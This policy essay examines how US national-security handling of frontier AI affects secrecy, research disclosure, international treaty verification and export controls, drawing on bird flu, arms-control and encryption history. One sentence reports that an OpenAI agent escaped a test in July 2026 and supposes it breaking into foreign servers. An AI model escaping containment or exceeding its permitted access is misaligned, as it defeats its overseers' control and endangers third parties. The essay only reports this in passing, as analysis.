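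Protect Democracy sued on 1 September after four agencies failed to answer its Freedom of Information Act requests. It had asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks. It had also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July without naming the companies involved. GOLD EAGLE depends on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress at least had an occasion to ask how the programme worked.

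A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right sent Trump a letter asking him to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold some parts, but thought the standards, requirements and structure should be public. They warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' position.

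The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, with no public rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The think tank, which signed the coalition letter, has no evidence that this happened, but objects that nobody could find out if it had. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

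The White House was more open about what the companies had promised in return. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House announced in late September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which covers independent audits and internal controls. The public could therefore read about the companies' checks on themselves but not about those the government would carry out.

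### The request to pause cryptography research

In 2026, AI companies freely published some of their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

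Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been privately telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. One fear was that China might steal the results. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* compares the resulting arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

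According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the companies to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. It is unclear whether every company complied. The two companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

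The episode involved both an informal request and withholding by the firms, and the information stayed secret for months. In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than even the companies had anticipated. The public got a warning and instructions but had no way to judge how urgent they were. VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is accurate, an intelligence agency has been deciding which models people can use, even though Trump has disclaimed licensing.

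Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, objected to slowing the research down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a Chinese laboratory is a few months behind, an American pause may mainly delay defenders, who need to know which systems are weak before they can replace them. The NSA's worry about theft is reasonable, since a company can't lose an attack it never developed, but it is mostly a reason to guard the results better. To justify slowing the research, the agency would need some grounds for thinking that other countries' researchers were unlikely to find the same weaknesses, and if it had any, it did not publish them.

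### What secrecy makes possible

This secrecy helps governments get access to models before release. No statute obliges a developer to give an unreleased model to the NSA, and a company whose business depends on that model is unlikely to do so without a promise of confidentiality. Early access can reveal vulnerabilities or routes to misuse before the public gets the model, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Without the framework, agencies might have to wait to test a model until its release, when attackers would also have access.

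The tests are also worth keeping secret. If the NSA published its benchmark questions, developers could train models on them, and the scores would mean less. A company that wanted to avoid review could aim for a score just under the threshold.

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw within days or weeks, but replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years because it is built into bank systems, phones, cars and industrial machinery. Publishing a working attack before the replacement is ready would expose people who could do nothing to protect themselves. Someone who has stored intercepted messages could also use the attack to decode them later.

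These are good reasons to withhold test questions, attack code and unfixed weaknesses, but they do little to justify hiding who reviews a model, how long the review takes or how a company can appeal. Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and cyber threat data in federal systems gives attackers a valuable target. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models and publishes much of its research, so early access is not a good enough reason for total silence.

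### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011, and it ended in publication. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 confirmed patients.

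Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel made up mainly of outside scientists, what the journals should do. In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals were free to ignore this advice, but they waited while officials tried to design a system for giving the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them.

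Nobody managed to build that system. In February 2012 a group of mostly influenza experts, meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, concluded that it could not be set up quickly and that redacted papers would be of little use. They preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories and health ministries could be trusted with the details. Countries where H5N1 was spreading might also have stopped supplying virus samples to foreign researchers if they could not see the results.

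The American board met again on 29 and 30 March, with revised versions of both papers. Its members heard from the two researchers and received a classified briefing. This time they voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. They judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and that international work on flu depended on sharing information. Fouchier had meanwhile clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it.

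Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier first had to get an export licence from the Dutch government, and applied for it under protest.

The board reversed its advice a little over three months after that advice became public, which is very fast for a security restriction. It helped that the whole dispute was public. The researchers wanted to publish, two independent journals had copies of the papers, and the board explained its reasons both times. No comparable outsiders are pushing to publish the cryptography findings of 2026, because the companies that made the findings also agreed to restrict them.

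After the bird flu dispute, the US government focused more on controlling which experiments it funded. On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, it issued a policy requiring agencies to review federally funded research that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and fell into one of seven categories of risky experiment. In February 2013, the health department added a special review for proposals to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. One condition for funding was that the researchers expected to share their results widely. The government was trying to decide about secrecy before there were any results to suppress. It could not easily do the same for frontier AI, because the leading developers pay for their own research.

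In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and assigned a health department committee to review new proposals. By early 2019 the committee had cleared both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories to resume this kind of work. The public learned of the decision from reporters at *Science* magazine, and the department did not release the committee's reviews. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for such dangerous experiments until they had a new policy.

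## What security treatment does to international verification

A government that hides its testing rules from its own legislators is unlikely to show them to a rival. An international agreement on AI would need similar disclosure, because each party would want to check that the others were complying. These checks, called verification, can range from a satellite photograph to a resident team of inspectors.

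In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why governments seldom agree to limit their arms, even though arms races leave both sides poorer. Fear of cheating does not fully explain it, because a country that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. A workable inspection must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the country that allows it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

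### The condition and an example

In their model, country B could secretly arm and country A wants to prevent it. Arming can stand for any forbidden work, including a banned AI training run. With the symbols slightly simplified, an agreement with inspections can hold only if it meets two conditions:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W_n-P)-k$$

$$1+\delta W_A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n+(1-\lambda)V_B]\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

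The first is the transparency condition. Its left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and its right side is what B hopes to gain. Each year a secret effort costs B $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$, while inspectors expose an unfinished effort with probability $\tau$. $W_n$ is what B would have once newly armed, $P$ is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and $S$ is the extra value the agreement creates for A and B to share. $\delta$, which is less than 1, is the weight they give next year compared with this one.

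The second is the security condition. $W_A$ is what A would get by breaking the agreement and exploiting whatever its inspectors had learned. $V_B$ is what B gets with no agreement, which matters because B could also expel the inspectors and arm openly. The left side is the total value needed to keep both countries in the agreement, and the right side is the total value available. More inspection raises $\tau$, which makes the first condition easier to meet, but it usually also raises $W_A$, which makes the second harder to meet.

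Suppose two countries, A and B, are negotiating a ban on very large AI training runs. The figures are invented. Each year's benefits are worth 1 and the annual discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. Without an agreement they race, which leaves A with 4 and B with 3 and wastes the other 3. A secret run would reduce B's payoff by 0.1 a year, have a 30 percent chance of succeeding each year, and leave B with 9 if it succeeded. Free access for inspectors would raise A's payoff in a renewed race by 2 and lower B's. Guided tours or sealed meters would raise A's payoff by only 0.5.

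| Method | Yearly chance of exposing cheating | Chance needed to deter B | Value needed to keep both sides in (10 available) | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 10% | 38% | Does not apply | No, B would cheat |
| Guided tours of data centres | 30% | 45% | 9.3 | No, B would cheat |
| Inspectors who can go anywhere and read any file | 95% | 66% | 10.6 | No, the access is worth too much to A |
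| Sealed meters that report only whether a very large run took place | 80% | 45% | 9.3 | Yes |

Until someone invents the meter, the two countries race and waste 3 out of 10, although both would prefer not to. The meter works even if neither country becomes more trusting.

The model assumes that each country acts like a single calculating person and that enough access will always reveal cheating. The second assumption was roughly true of missiles but is less obviously true of software that fits on a portable drive.

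Security treatment can tighten both conditions. If officials put AI work on military sites, an inspector sees more worth exploiting, so $W_A$ rises. If they believe a lead in AI would be decisive, $W_n$ rises and so does the temptation to cheat.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that hid the weapons work also ran his personal security, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. Iraq so had good reason to fear the inspectors, but the United States took its refusals as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war without the trade-off between transparency and security. That seems too confident, since some American officials wanted Saddam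 gone anyway. The case still shows that handing inspections to an international body solves the problem only if both sides trust it to keep spies out.

### Inspections that security officials accepted

Weapons treated as a national security matter can still be open to international inspection, as they were under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. American and Soviet diplomats, generals and intelligence officers negotiated the treaty while each side had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. It eliminated all of both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

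Satellites could not verify it, because the missile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

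The second round, which began in 1985, succeeded with narrower inspections. Each country let the other keep inspectors at the gates of one missile plant, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Inspection was difficult because the banned SS-20 missile looked much like the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. American engineers devised a sensor for the Soviet plant that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a radiation detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

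According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk, concluding that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A later book by Vaynman puts more weight on political change at home, such as a new leader, which creates uncertainty and can make rivals willing to gamble on an agreement with intensive verification. Both explanations fit the Soviet case, because Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and a new leader is freer to doubt the generals he inherited.

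The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and extends inspection to private industry. Members declare their stockpiles and the plants that handle certain chemicals, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects both. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a site in another member state. The inspected country can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, locking away papers and negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter, a procedure known as managed access. In 1984 the United States called for inspections anywhere at any time, but in 1991 it retreated to something like managed access.

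Governments accepted this much openness partly because their armies no longer placed much value on chemical weapons. The American chemical industry did not want the public to associate it with poison gas, and it helped design and test the inspection procedures. Congress still restricted inspections in 1998, letting the president refuse any that might threaten national security and barring inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. No government has requested a challenge inspection. Even so, inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria, which Wasil and colleagues discuss as the main case of non-compliance, used chemical weapons after joining the convention.

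Nuclear inspections have worked better than their critics feared. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Russian arsenals, and on nuclear tests. He found no known major failure by the strongest verification system of each kind, although few serious attempts at cheating are known. Weaker systems did fail, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections of its declared sites.

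Good verification could not preserve these treaties once political relations worsened. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in February 2023 Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

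### The inspections Washington refused

From 1995 an international working group tried to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons. By spring 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, accept randomly chosen visits, and undergo an investigation if another member accused them of breaking the ban.

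On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes to it would be enough. He argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information, and that the protocol might weaken export controls. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he was claiming that the draft failed both conditions.

His argument had some merit. A weapons programme can grow germs from a single vial in the kind of equipment used to make vaccines, and can clean up within hours. Pharmaceutical companies also had more to lose from inspection than most chemical companies, because the organisms and processes an inspector would want to examine were often their most valuable secrets. Several US allies still thought an imperfect protocol would be better than none.

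The United States also had biodefence secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a small germ factory and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials said the work was purely defensive and legal. Inspectors would still have asked about it, and other governments might not have believed the answers. It is hard to say how much these secrets mattered, because the new Bush administration was also sceptical of multilateral treaties in general. The working group never agreed on a text.

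### Four ways to check on AI

Large data centres are hard to hide, but what they are used for is hard to verify. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that satellites could find concealed data centres by their heat. Similarly, the naval powers of the 1920s could limit battleships without inspections because each one took years to build in plain view. They could not agree to limit military aircraft, because any factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Data centres present the same difficulty, because the chips that answer customers' questions can also train a forbidden model.

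*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that there is no undeclared large-scale computing. The main proposals address different parts of this work.

The simplest verification method is to locate and count the chips. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a code that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and at most $12.5 million a year for the servers. An owner can distort the distance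 estimate by delaying replies or using unusually fast lines, and the system cannot detect chips that are crated or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy for inspection.

Location checks reveal where chips are and roughly how many there are, but not how they are used. This method is also the closest to adoption, because Washington wants it to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The semiconductor industry's trade group called such measures "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips,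 told him it could track its chips.

Security treatment is funding verification technology, but in a form that a rival has reason to reject. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such functions. Export controls have also given China a reason to hide how many chips it has, because an honest count would expose smuggled chips and the routes they took. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China, as well as servers that both governments trusted.

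Inspectors could also visit data centres to count chips, compare serial numbers and check how the machines are connected. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site visits as highly effective and well established, but also as the most invasive of the methods they compare for locating chips. Inspectors can still be deceived during a visit. According to a 2026 indictment, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels after shipping the real ones to China, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspection by video is cheaper, but real-time deepfakes could show a compliant building that does not exist.

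An inspector who visits a data centre learns the layout of the building, its network and its defences, and perhaps who else uses it. Any classified work in the same halls makes the visit far more sensitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. The US government has partly done the opposite. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which both do nuclear weapons work. The sites have land and power, but the US is unlikely ever to admit a Chinese inspector to them.

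The third approach is to keep records of how the chips were used. Chips could log their own work, or separate devices could record the data passing between chips. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of the declared work on a separate computer and compare the results. They could also use power meters to check that the declared jobs account for all the electricity used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records everything entering or leaving a cluster of chips, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

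Recent experiments are encouraging but small. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and flagged anything different. The system caught nearly all hidden training, even when he had disguised it in several ways. But if the operator secretly ran training while the verifier was making the reference recordings, the system could miss later cheating and give no sign of a problem. Security features on commercial chips are also weaker than a treaty would require, because their designers did not expect attacks from a government with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds this gap substantial but narrowing, and cites an estimate that high physical security could take several years.

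Records of computing use reveal what a developer is working on, how much effort it is investing and when it is likely to finish. Companies would want to keep this from competitors, and armed forces would want to keep it from everyone. The likely compromise is to exempt military computers, as the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. In a treaty between rivals, a country that wanted to cheat could then do the forbidden work on its exempt computers. Each country's intelligence agency would also suspect the other side of hiding a transmitter in the monitoring devices, and might be tempted to hide one itself.

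The most ambitious proposal is to check a model's properties without handing it over. The owner would load the model onto a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The cluster would run agreed tests and release only the results. This comes closest to the INF sensor, since it could show whether a model can help design a pathogen without exposing the model. Inspectors would still need evidence that the model they tested was the one in use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that AI has no equivalent of the missile detectors yet, because methods for examining a model's inner workings are too immature to satisfy experts on all sides.

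Secrecy about the tests would be a serious obstacle to international verification. The United States could not use its classified hacking benchmarks in a joint check without showing a rival which attacks it fears and how it measures them. The two countries would have to write a second set of tests that they could share, and might then disagree about whether those tests measured the right thing.

None of the technical methods is ready for use against a state determined to evade them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but expected their chip-based and device-based methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. They see more immediate promise in whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Security treatment also hinders these methods. An engineer who tells a foreign inspector about a secret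 training run at a commercial company might be breaking a contract, but the same conversation could be espionage if the run is classified.

### What Trump and Xi put in writing

The United States and China are not yet negotiating over any of these methods. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their officials had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September 2026, although Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. Xi was in Washington that week and called for AI to stay under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

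The two governments did publish matching accounts of two smaller steps, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They would hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

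If an AI agent escaped from an American test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into Chinese servers, a quick call through the incident channel might persuade Beijing that the breach was not an attack. But the caller would have to explain what had happened, and some of the explanation might be classified.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). At about the same time, he rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The day after the meeting, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne,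 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The disputes the leaders left unresolved include AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

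The two governments wrote down only commitments that need no verification, since neither would gain much by cheating on a dialogue or a telephone line. The promise about military decisions would be among the hardest to check, because whether an officer has to approve a strike can depend on a software setting that a government could change overnight inside some of its most secret systems. An unwritten promise may still help by giving cautious officials on each side something to cite, but neither government can hold the other to its terms, because no one has published any.

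### A higher price

Treating a subject as a national security matter does not rule out international verification. The 1987 INF Treaty provided for inspections of Soviet missiles, and few subjects have been more central to national security. The treaty is weaker evidence that AI will follow the same path, because its inspectors had to look for large metal objects at known factories, while a treaty on AI might have to cover most of the computing industry.

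Security treatment makes international verification harder, mainly by adding secrets that inspectors must not see. The Antarctic Treaty has let its parties inspect one another's stations freely since the Cold War, when the superpowers agreed on little else, partly because the stations hold few secrets worth stealing. Missile inspections required special sensors and years of negotiation about where each inspector could stand. For biological weapons, the United States decided that the burdens of inspection were too great. AI could prove as easy to inspect as the Antarctic stations or as hard as weapons, depending a good deal on where governments put their data centres and what else they do there.

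Governments will also pay more for verification when they are frightened. Baker expects states to be willing to spend less on verification for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because AI security has been a lower priority, but he thinks this could change as the dangers become more pressing. Security officials may be the only people in government with the money to develop sensors good enough to verify a treaty. They are also the most likely to want an exemption for their own computers. A government that wanted a treaty would need their help to develop the sensors but could not let them decide the exemptions, much as Gorbachev did not let his generals decide on inspections.

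Baker's history suggests starting with limited inspections. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced weaker ones, and the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the long-range missiles they cared about more. The equivalent for AI might be a count of chips at a few commercial data centres in each country. It would catch very little cheating, but inspectors would learn which tricks to expect, and both governments would learn how many of their secrets inspections actually put at risk.

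## Leaving by change of law: encryption and satellites

A government can stop treating its own companies' products as weapons by changing its export rules. Unlike an inspection treaty, this does not require a rival's consent. The United States has made this change for encryption and for commercial communications satellites. Encryption has not returned to the weapons list, but Congress put satellites back on it less than three years after they had left, and most of them then stayed there for about fifteen years.

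### What moving between the lists changes

US law divides sensitive exports between two lists. The State Department licenses items on the Munitions List, which covers military goods. The Commerce Department licenses items on the Commerce Control List, which mostly covers goods with both civilian and military uses. To move an item from the first list to the second, State publishes a rule removing it and Commerce publishes another adding it. Under the US Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the president must first give two congressional committees 30 days' notice and describe any controls that will replace the old ones. Congress can also order a move by statute.

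GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), testimony to the Senate from Congress's auditors, explained that the State Department could act on national security and foreign policy without regard to commercial interests, while the Commerce Department had to consider trade as well. State usually consulted only the Defense Department. Commerce consulted four other agencies, but a Commerce official made the first decision when the agencies disagreed. State controlled munitions to every country and could refuse a licence just by saying that the export was against US interests. Commerce controlled particular goods to particular countries for stated reasons, worked to deadlines and told exporters more about why it had turned them down.

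Moving an item to Commerce can also reduce oversight. State had to notify Congress of every satellite export, while Commerce had to do so only for items under anti-terrorism controls. A move also adds little judicial review. Courts may not review the president's decision to add an item to the Munitions List, and the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts Commerce's export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone Yet* (1999) described a constitutional claim as about the only way for an exporter to get into court. The order that shut down two AI models in June 2026 came from Commerce, so security powers can still be used on an item on the more commercial of the two lists.

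### The agency and the mathematicians

Until the 1970s, governments and armies did nearly all the serious work on encryption. Then university researchers, including Martin Hellman at Stanford, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or notice weaknesses in their existing codes.

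In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to a professional society for engineers to warn that some papers at its next symposium might break the arms export law. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the symposium went ahead, and that professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back them. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

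The government also applied official pressure. In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device, using a power that Congress had made permanent in 1951. He faced two years in prison if he described the device to anyone but federal agents. The patent office gave him no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, officials lifted both orders that year. In 1980 the NSA objected to two research proposals before the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science. The foundation paid for both anyway, but one of the researchers had to give officials up to 60 days to review any results that might need classifying before releasing them.

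A nine-member group of academics and officials, including the NSA's top lawyer, then looked for a compromise. It considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It chose voluntary review instead, in which authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted, and an author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with three members chosen by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply. Davida, who was in the group, dissented because he thought voluntary review might lead to compulsory review.

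The NSA objected to only two of the first 46 or so papers, and settled both cases with the authors. It still feared that a "blockbuster" discovery could slip through. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* argued that the system had failed. Wallerstein doubted that the system would transfer easily to other fields, since cryptography then had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. But the system did at least have a published procedure and a right of appeal, unlike the NSA's 2026 request that AI companies pause their work on breaking encryption.

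### From the Clipper chip to open export

By the early 1990s businesses needed encryption to trade over computer networks, and anyone could get it. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, gave away an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting a munition without a licence, then dropped the case.

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise that it called "voluntary" (ACM 1994). Telephone makers would install the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. Civil liberties groups and software companies opposed the plan. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access.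 Few people bought the phones, and foreign customers had no reason to want a chip whose keys the US government held.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" either, which would include publishing them where foreigners could read them. He sued in February 1995, challenging the export rules themselves. In April 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Patel, held that a program's source code (the text a programmer writes) counts as speech under the First Amendment.

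President Clinton moved non-military encryption to Commerce that November. In a memorandum to his officials, the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), he cited the growing use of encryption for privacy and the importance of the market to the US economy. He also ordered that encryption return to the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law that did not let Commerce control it adequately.

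At first the change of list made less difference than it seemed. Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreigners could already buy the same product elsewhere. Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) removed that duty for encryption, on the grounds that neither the public nor a court could examine the facts without exposing classified information. Clinton also gave the Justice Department a vote on licences. He issued the order under emergency powers because Congress had let the ordinary export statute expire in 1994.

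The administration also used the new rules to revive the idea behind Clipper. Companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a short review. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996), they could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop or market products that let officials recover the text. Commerce would check their progress every six months. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key would have 65,536 times as many to try with 56 bits as with 40. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, mocked the plan in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) and warned that it would create a worldwide surveillance system without privacy safeguards. In 1998 another civil liberties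 group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days, so even the stronger products were no longer safe.

Bernstein won repeatedly in court, but the government kept changing the rules he was challenging. Patel struck down the State Department's rules in December 1996, weeks after Clinton had ordered the move to Commerce, and struck down Commerce's in August 1997. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her. The majority in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) objected that officials had "boundless discretion", that a case could sit with the president indefinitely, and that no court could review the final decision. The rules let people freely export a program printed in a book but required a licence for the same program on a floppy disk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of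 Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, in most cases after a technical review. Programmers could post open source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for ordinary retail products, and the restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism stayed in place. That October the Commerce Department dropped the distinction between private and government buyers for the European Union and eight other countries.

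### Why it got out, and what the NSA kept

Commercial demand probably mattered most. The academics of the late 1970s had good lawyers and good arguments but no large industry supporting them, and they ended up with voluntary review of their papers. By 1999 software companies and civil liberties groups were lobbying together, and more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax export controls on encryption.

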